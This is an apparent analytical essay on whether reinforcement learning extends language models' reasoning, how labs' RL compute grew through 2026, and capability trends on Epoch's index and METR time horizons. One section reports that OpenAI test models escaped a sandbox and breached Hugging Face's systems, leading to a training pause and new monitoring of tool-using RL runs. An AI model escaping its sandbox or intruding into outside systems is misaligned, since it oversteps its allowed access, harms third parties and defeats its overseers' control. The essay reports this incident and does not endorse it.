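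- For code they used two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and benchmarks that run each program against test cases.
- For visual reasoning they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on geometry problems and tested it on mathematics questions with images, leaving out the multiple-choice ones.

Only the mathematics tests started from true base models. In the other two sets of tests, the starting model had already had some fine-tuning, because open developers had found RL unstable when applied directly to a base model. The largest k was 1,024 on the AIME and a few other mathematics tests, and 128 on most of the other mathematics tests.

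With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored well above the base models, by nearly 30 points in one AIME comparison. As the number of attempts allowed (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Results on code and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

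The lists of solved problems show a similar pattern. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one 20, only one of them new. RL had made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, but the trained model no longer solved a few that the starting model had.

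### Ruling out lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1,024 could mean very little. Coding benchmarks are less vulnerable to lucky guesses, since a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every chain of thought that ended in the right answer. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such questions, and the RL-trained model had at least one to 23 of its 25.

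The researchers first removed AIME problems that were easy to guess. They repeatedly asked the base model for answers without any reasoning, and dropped a problem if the model got it right sometimes but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, on which the pass@k curves looked much as before. The base model had valid solutions to five of the six hardest of these problems it had solved, setting aside one ambiguous case, and the RL-trained model had valid solutions to four of six. On the visual problems, both models had valid solutions to seven of the eight hardest.

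Lucky guessing therefore doesn't explain the result. However, the AIME check covers only a few problems, and the gap it is meant to support is just four problems.

### The size of the gap

The paper also reports its own RL run on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH set. The model was then tested on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. The scores are percentages.

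| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had barely changed. All six RL algorithms tested beat the base model on MATH500 at k = 256, though by little more than a point at most, and three also slightly beat it on Omni-MATH. The paper's summary that base models "consistently surpass" RL-trained ones at large k is too strong for these runs. It would be fairer to say that RL left the number of solvable problems about the same.

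The loss appeared with longer training. By step 450, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on those problems, but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the unseen Omni-MATH problems. That looks like overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems instead of a general skill. Some of the narrowing may come from the small problem set, and a laboratory with millions of problems might see less of it.

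### Reaching RL-like scores by sampling alone

If RL only draws out existing ability, another way of drawing it out should work about as well. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same gains from a base model without further training.

Karan and Du's method favours whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability. Lowering the "temperature", a common shortcut, favours probable tokens one at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose a model begins with word A 40% of the time and can then continue in only one way. It begins with word B 60% of the time and then splits evenly between three continuations, so each complete B answer has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities of the first words gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B is more likely. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12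 for B, so A is more likely. They use the fourth power, which sharpens the preference further.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this by rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the old version or the new one by a rule that favours whichever is more probable under the sharpened distribution.
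4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The program never checks whether the answer is right. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on MATH500, the coding benchmark HumanEval, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
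| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After RL training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, RL added 28.9 points. Sampling at low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of that gain, and the full method achieved 87%. The method beat RL on coding, but the RL training had covered only mathematics. The method's largest advantages over RL were on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where RL added less than a point on MATH500 and lowered the coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

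The result is good evidence that a short RL run on a small model mostly sharpens preferences the model already has. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models like o1, which write far more. The answers here averaged 679 tokens, and at that length the method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 130 at 10,000 tokens. A model trained with RL doesn't need these extra tokens, so the training would be worthwhile even if the elicitation claim were entirely correct.

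### Questions lost and gained

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested models with more attempts per question. They compared Nvidia's ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an RL method designed to keep its answers varied over a long training run, with its starting model. Each model made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each question on five other benchmarks, which covered factual recall, logic, code, language and science.

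On average across five mathematics benchmarks, RL raised the success rate of a single attempt from 54.5% to 65.4%. In the first version of the paper, both models solved the same 2,203 questions across all eleven benchmarks. The starting model alone solved another 135, and the RL-trained model alone solved 26.

Some of the losses are luck, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 8,192 attempts has only a 63% chance of solving it in any given set of 8,192. Two tests of the same model would therefore give different results on some problems. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses were five times as common. They were still small, at about 6% of the problems the starting model could solve.

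The starting model also complicates the comparison. It was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, so it had already learned indirectly from one large RL run. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of imitation, called distillation, does expand the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues were therefore measuring what a second round of RL added.

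The pattern also had exceptions. On some logic puzzles, including a graph-colouring task and a planning task, ProRL solved nearly everything, while its starting model struggled even with thousands of attempts. The ProRL team and other researchers have reported such gains as evidence against the elicitation claim. Results on *MATH-Beyond* fit the claim better. This benchmark consists of school-level mathematics problems chosen because open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail them even after heavy sampling, and ProRL also did poorly on it with 1,024 attempts per problem.

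### Why RL might stay close to the base model

Yue and colleagues explain their results by comparing language with Go. A Go program can start from random play and still learn, since even a random player sometimes wins. A language model that wrote random text would essentially never solve a mathematics problem, so RL has to begin with a pretrained model that already writes sensible attempts. This starting point also limits what RL can learn, because attempts that stray far from what the base model would write are usually nonsense and fail, and training then makes them even rarer.

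Wu and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. RL learns only from the model's own attempts, so training can never reward a correct answer that has zero probability. In practice, a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny chance, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues therefore use a threshold, for example one in 10,000, below which a training run is unlikely to see the answer. At 16 attempts a visit, an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 would turn up about once in every 6,250 visits to the problem.

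They also derive what an idealized form of RL does to the answers the model can produce:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how strongly training favors correct answers. If the base model solves a problem 4% of the time by one method and 1% by another, and training multiplies the weight of correct answers by 20, the weights become 80 for the first method, 20 for the second and 95 for failure. Dividing by their total gives 41%, 10% and 49%. The success rate rises from 5% to 51%, but the first method remains four times as common as the second.

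This formula explains why RL stays close to the base model, but not why RL-trained models fail on some problems the base model can solve. Under it, the chance of a correct answer rises on every problem the base model can solve at all, so pass@k should never fall. The losses must come from the ways real training differs from the ideal. A small batch of attempts may not include the rarer method, which becomes rarer still each time training reinforces the common one. The same parameters also serve every problem, so a habit that helps on one kind can displace an approach that another kind needs. Lower randomness in the model's output explains only part of the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of the RL-trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

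The weakest step in the argument is the move from single answers to abilities. Suppose a problem takes three steps, and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 8,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reward it. But if RL on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the success rate becomes 12.5%, even though the model never solved the hard problem during training. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on k, the number of attempts allowed, so saying that the base model could already solve the problem means little without giving k. The base model has a 12% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts and a 64% chance in 8,192. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a program typing random tokens would eventually write a correct proof.

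### Did not, cannot, or will run out

The papers support the claim that RL, as run in these experiments, did not extend what the models could do. Yue and colleagues write about "current" methods and leave open whether scaling up RL could eventually take a model past its base. In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues limit the conclusion to current RL "in the open-source community" and list more compute, more varied data and interaction with tools as possible ways past the limit. Wu and colleagues have since changed their subtitle from *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin* to *Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin*. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, the kind that reasoning models use.)

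These experiments used far less RL compute than frontier laboratories do. The longest training run that Yue and colleagues report doing themselves had 450 steps of 128 problems, with 8 attempts at each, or about 460,000 attempts. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, the total would be under 4 billion. The settings DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero allow for more than 40 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is about 500 times as many. The talk also includes a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger model that the French company Mistral trained with RL alone, and according to the slides the result holds there too. That answers part of the objection about small models, but a preliminary result on one model is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what happens with a hundred times more RL.

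Some commentators took the finding to mean that RL cannot extend ability. AI, But Simple's *The Best NeurIPS Papers of 2025, Simply Explained* (2026) summarizes the paper under the heading "Reinforcement Learning Does Not Increase LLM Reasoning Capacity", which drops the word "current" and so presents a result about particular models as a general law. The argument about zero probabilities comes closest to proving such a law, but it doesn't apply to real language models. The puzzles that a model learned to solve through ProRL also count against the law, unless the starting model would have solved them given enough attempts.

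A forecaster would also want to know whether gains from RL compute will run out unless the base model improves. None of these papers predicts that, though Nesov came close when he suggested that the size of the base model might force RL training to stop early. Of the three claims, only this one implies anything about future releases. If it is true, each increase in RL compute on the same base model should eventually produce smaller gains, and a better base model should make RL productive again. If RL merely stays within the base model's range, scores can still rise for years, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts can improve a lot before it solves it every time.

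On Omni-MATH, none of the six algorithms got pass@1 on the test problems much above 28%, while the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Yue and colleagues treat that gap of about 40 points as potential that current methods leave unused. A method that closed it would more than double pass@1 without adding any ability the base model lacked. A larger k would raise the 69.1%, so it is not a fixed ceiling, and RL might stall well short of it.

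If RL only draws out what the base model already has, a better base model would give it more to draw out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a newer base model, describes open base models with 35 and 120 billion parameters that can solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt, though they seldom do. On this view, those rare successes are what RL has to work with. Adopting new base models, as laboratories did in 2026, would then be a way to keep getting gains from RL, although a company can have other reasons to replace a base model, such as lower running costs.

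## How far RL compute actually grew

The optimists' first claim was that RL compute would grow by orders of magnitude. Most forecasters who expected a slowdown agreed, adding only that this growth would slow once RL compute caught up with the compute used for the rest of training.

Laboratories have released little data on how much their RL compute grew. DeepSeek and Nvidia published the GPU-hours that their RL runs took. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), compares the model's RL compute with earlier runs but gives no amount. OpenAI published charts without units. For its 2026 flagship, it gave only the number of GPUs used for the whole training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Analysts have estimated some of the missing figures.

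The table collects these figures, with percentages relative to the pretraining compute of each model's own base. Some figures cover all post-training, which includes training on example answers as well as RL.

| Model | Released | RL compute | Who says so | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 5,000 H800-hours, 0.2% (all post-training) | DeepSeek | Disclosed |
| R1-Zero | Jan 2025 | 101,000 H800-hours, 3.8% | DeepSeek | Disclosed |
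| R1 | Jan 2025 | A further 41,000 H800-hours, 1.5% | DeepSeek | Disclosed |
| R1 | Jan 2025 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about $1 million, 20% | Epoch AI | Estimated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Under 5% (all post-training) | Kourabi and Patel | Estimated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Apr 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours, about 10^23 FLOP, under 1% | Nvidia and Epoch AI | Hours disclosed, the rest estimated |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 10 times o1 | OpenAI | Read off a chart |
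| Phi-4-reasoning | Apr 2025 | Under 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% | Epoch AI | Estimated from Microsoft's settings |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 10 times Grok 3, about 100% | xAI | Multiple disclosed, share read off a chart |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | About 10 times o3 | Ord | Inferred from token use |
| Gemini 3 | Nov 2025 | More than Gemini 2.5 Pro, still small | Kourabi and Patel | Estimated |
| Qwen models | As of Jan 2026 | About 5% (all post-training) | Kourabi and Patel | Estimated |
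| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | Unknown share of a run on over 100,000 GPUs | OpenAI | Total disclosed |

### Checking an estimate against the bill

DeepSeek is the only developer in the table whose figures outsiders can compare with an earlier estimate. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Its supplementary material put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. The $294,000 covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour, with 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for producing example answers to train on.

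The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU hours for pretraining the base model, so the two RL runs together used 5.3% as much GPU time as pretraining. R1-Zero alone used 3.8%, which agrees with the 3.75% that Khatri and colleagues calculated.

Epoch AI's 20% estimate was too high, and its $1 million estimate was too high by a factor of about 3.5. Its estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP can't be right either. An H800 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 142,000 hours at full speed would come to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and chips usually run far below full speed during RL. Using 8-bit arithmetic would raise the maximum by about half. When Epoch AI converted Nvidia's 140,000 hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra into FLOP, it assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak. The same assumption gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for DeepSeek's two runs, a quarter of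 the original estimate.

Josh You's convergence forecast started from that figure. Starting four times lower adds about 0.6 orders of magnitude to the growth needed, or two to three months at the rate he assumed, so the mistake changes his dates only slightly.

The measured growth in compute depends on what gets counted. R1's own RL took only 41,000 GPU-hours, but R1 learned partly from examples that R1-Zero had generated, so leaving out R1-Zero understates what R1 needed. The $294,000 bill also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. The growth was steep on any of these counts. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours on post-training for V3 and 147,000 for R1, 29 times as many on the same base model.

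### From a hundredth of a percent to parity

Other developers used even less RL, either in absolute terms or as a share of training compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with RL for only 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length Epoch AI read off a chart, that is 460 million tokens, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nvidia's RL run for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's two runs, but Nvidia started from a much larger base model, so RL's share of training compute was only about 0.4%.

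Neither case is strong evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier, because both companies benefited from RL runs that others had paid for. Before RL, Nvidia had trained its model on R1's output, and Microsoft had used output from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Kourabi and Patel's estimates cover larger companies, but they give no method or source. The estimates count all post-training, so RL's share must be smaller. They thought Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch was less than 5% of its pretraining compute, and that Google raised this share for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with its rivals. They also counted the coding tasks for DeepSeek's later V3.2, but that count can't be converted into compute without the number and length of the attempts at each task.

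Grok 4 is the outlier. xAI used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale" and reported more than ten times the compute of earlier RL training. Ord describes a chart from the launch video that suggests RL and pretraining compute had become about equal. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, called the tenfold increase over Grok 3 the most striking statistic of the launch.

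If both claims are right, Grok 3's RL stage already used about a tenth as much compute as Grok 4's pretraining. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so this tenfold increase in RL compute took about five months, the slow end of Josh You's range of three to five months.

Other claims from the launch are harder to fit together. R&D World reported Elon Musk's statement that total training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Suppose Grok 3 used P for pretraining and R for RL. If Grok 4's RL compute was 10R and its pretraining was the same size, its total was 20R. For that to be ten times Grok 3's total,

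20R = 10 × (P + R), so R = P

Grok 3's RL compute would then already have matched its pretraining compute, so Grok 4's parity would not be new. At least one of the three statements must be imprecise. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed that the company used ten times more RL compute than any rival, but rivals had published no figures he could have used for the comparison.

xAI also did not say whether its tenfold figure includes the sixfold gain in compute efficiency that it credited to new infrastructure and algorithms. If it does, chip time less than doubled.

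Any absolute figure has to rely on Epoch AI's estimate that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI warned that the xAI public statements it used were often vague. If half of that training was RL, the RL cost about $245 million and took 123 million GPU-hours, nearly 900 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero and R1 combined. But the two companies have very different resources, and no single developer has documented growth of that size.

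### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's only known increase in RL compute is tenfold, from o1 to o3. Ord noticed that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. Since the first gap came with ten times the RL compute, he concluded that RL compute probably also grew tenfold from o3 to GPT-5. This inference is weak because better training methods or a better base model would also save tokens.

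GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, even though it used more RL. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gets the same performance from a base model that cost only $20 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and the company can spend some of the saving on more post-training.

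OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run in RL environments, and each new recipe needs many experiments. OpenAI also lacked enough good post-training data, and it was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

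In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that raises its post-training spending from $2 million to $20 million matches its pretraining spending, but the whole run still costs only $40 million. RL can therefore catch up with a model's own pretraining while remaining far below the largest training runs, and further still below Amodei's hundreds of millions. Josh You's forecast was about reaching the frontier of total training compute, which is harder than matching pretraining.

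In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected this gap to close because post-training compute was growing too fast to continue "for much more than a year" without dominating the compute budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, according to Axios, so the prediction looks right. OpenAI did not say how the run's compute was split between pretraining and RL.

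### The part of the bill that final runs leave out

All of these figures are for the final runs that produced released models. Josh You had warned that experiments might cost far more, and later evidence supports him. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

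| | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. For the two Chinese companies, the spending totals come from company filings, but the final-run costs are estimates. Denain and Wu took the FLOP for each model released about a quarter after the spending and converted it into dollars using assumed chip speeds and rental prices. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%.

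These shares cover pretraining as well as RL, so they don't show how much RL experiments cost. They explain how GPT-5's final run could shrink while OpenAI's research grew. Epoch AI, working from press reports of the company's projections, estimated OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share went to RL of all kinds, but even 5% of the 2025 figure would be $450 million, more than the total cost of many final runs.

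Spending on RL and pretraining can also be equal in dollars but not in FLOP, so xAI's chart would show parity in only one of the two units. Chips run less efficiently in RL because the model spends most of its time writing attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assumed that chips reach 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. A lab that spends the same amount of money on each therefore performs perhaps twice as many operations in pretraining.

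### Holds on RL runs in 2026

Forecasters had listed many things that might slow RL, including shortages of chips, money and problems to train on, and the cost of experiments. None of the forecasts described earlier included a laboratory stopping its own runs for safety reasons.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold.

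Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and customer products continued during the pause, and OpenAI stressed that it "did not halt all research". The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when *Path to Astra* was published four days later.

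A two-week pause has little effect by itself. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it grows about 5% in two weeks. At the earlier pace of tenfold every four months, it would grow about 30% in that time, so a pause matters most during the kind of rapid growth the optimists described.

The new monitoring may matter more because it is ongoing. For models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL training that involves tools. It estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely by workload. RL consists mostly of inference, so in the worst case a fixed compute budget yields a sixth less RL than before. At fourfold annual growth, a laboratory would make that up in about seven weeks.

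### Scoring the two forecasts

In May 2025, Josh You forecast that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 and then grow only as fast as they did.

The condition held for at least a few months. xAI's step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 took about five months, and if Ord's inference is right, OpenAI's step from o3 to GPT-5 took about four. If xAI's chart is accurate, convergence came in July 2025, two months after the forecast was published and earlier than it predicted. This was partly because xAI started much closer to convergence than the forecast assumed. Grok 3's RL compute was probably around a tenth of a frontier run's, while that of R1, which Josh You used as a stand-in, was less than a hundredth.

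The forecast was probably too early for the other leading laboratories. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity, and the January 2026 estimates still put Google well short of it. "By 2026" could mean before the year began or at some point during it. The forecast was right if one leading developer is enough, and probably wrong if most of them had to reach parity before 2026. If they had until the end of 2026, nobody outside the companies can judge the forecast, because the table has no usable figure for a frontier model released that year. For the same reason, no one can check whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year.

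Amodei's January 2025 statement about "hundreds of millions and billions" in RL spending was even looser, because it had no deadline. If the estimate of $245 million for Grok 4's RL is right, spending reached the hundreds of millions within six months. That estimate rests on a chart without units and an uncertain figure for the total, but it is more than 800 times what DeepSeek paid for its two RL runs. Amodei was therefore right that spending would rise, even if the estimate is several times too high.

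There is no comparable evidence of RL runs costing billions of dollars. Astra is the most likely candidate, but at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs would take roughly five to seven months to use $1 billion of computing time, and OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted.

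## Whether capabilities rose as fast and as widely as promised

RL spending grew roughly as the optimists expected. They had also promised faster progress than in the pretraining era, and gains beyond mathematics and code. Judging the pace requires a single scale that covers models from before and after September 2024. The most complete one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that took several of the benchmarks, so it can compare models that have few tests in common. The scale is arbitrary, according to the data site Globaia. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The 20-point gain between those two models took almost 14 months.

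### Two years of releases on one scale

These scores come from Epoch AI's table as of August 2026, except for Astra's, which Epoch AI published in September. The last column gives Epoch AI's 90% intervals.

| Model | Released | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
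| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
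| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 167 | – |

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The table covers only the released model, and the rise from the o1 preview to that release was 19 points a year. If the December model was equally good, the rise up to the announcement was 42 points a year. Outsiders can't check the December model's score, so 19 is the safer figure.

The table stops in September because Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. Under the new method, Globaia shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead at 174 and the original GPT-4 at 122, down from 126 in the August table. The change may also have raised newer models' scores, so the 174 isn't directly comparable with Astra's 167.

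### The pace of OpenAI's main line

OpenAI's flagship models give the longest unbroken series from one company.

| From | To | Points gained | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 13.9 | 218 | 23 |
| o1 | GPT-5 | 7.3 | 233 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 210 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.5 | 182 | 21 |

OpenAI's line rose about 16.5 points a year over the whole span. Epoch AI puts the trend for the best available model from any company at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and an earlier analysis put it at about 15. OpenAI's gains were much faster than that trend in 2024, somewhat slower for the next 15 months, and faster again in 2026.

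These rates depend partly on the choice of endpoints. Measured from the o1 preview instead of the full o1, the gain to GPT-5 was 16 points a year, with no sign of a slump. The 2026 acceleration was also uneven. OpenAI gained at 13 points a year from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and then 5.9 points in the eight weeks before Astra. Measurement error adds further uncertainty, since the pace after GPT-5 could have been anywhere from 8 to 15 points a year, depending on where GPT-5.4's score falls within its interval.

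The choice of index edition matters less. An Epoch AI table with data to December 2025 lists o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8, a few tenths below the August 2026 figures. Most models' scores changed by less than a point between the two editions, although GPT-5.2's changed by 1.3. With the older scores, the pace from o1 to GPT-5 is 12 points a year instead of 11.

### A faster trend that began before o1

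Epoch AI dates the faster trend to April 2024, five months before the o1 preview. It estimates gains of about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 after it, and says the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL.

The best ECI score rose only 1.4 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and April 2024. It then rose 2.4 points in ten weeks with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. The best score among non-reasoning models continued to rise, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or 11 points a year. Epoch AI's figure for such models is only 6 points a year because it includes the period of slow growth after GPT-4.

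This evidence isn't firm enough to rule out RL as the main cause. The 90% interval for GPT-4 is about nine points wide, and Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are even less certain. Another series, METR's time horizons, has a break in its trend in October 2024, just after the o1 preview. But RL can't explain the whole doubling of the pace, because part of the speedup came before RL was scaled up.

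In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to four measures of ability, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to data up to a cutoff, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

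The steeper slope after the jump fits the optimists' forecasts, at least up to April 2026, whereas a return to the old slope would have fit the idea of a short burst. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, though, so Epoch AI would not commit to a precise growth rate. It also pointed out that longer answers and heavier use of RL arrived within the same few months.

### METR's time horizons

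METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against that time. At the end of 2024 the best model was o1, with a horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). A year later OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached 2 hours 53 minutes.

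The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reported that the model set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but reached only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. METR's upper estimate for the 50% figure was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of long tasks.

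METR revised the series twice in early 2026. In January, with *Time Horizon 1.1*, it dropped flawed tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's was 3 hours 34 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was one hour. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series, which began in 2019.

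In March METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day pace, so the correction barely changes the trend. Later estimates are nearer four months per doubling, and Globaia's chart of METR's data shows 129 days from 2023 onward.

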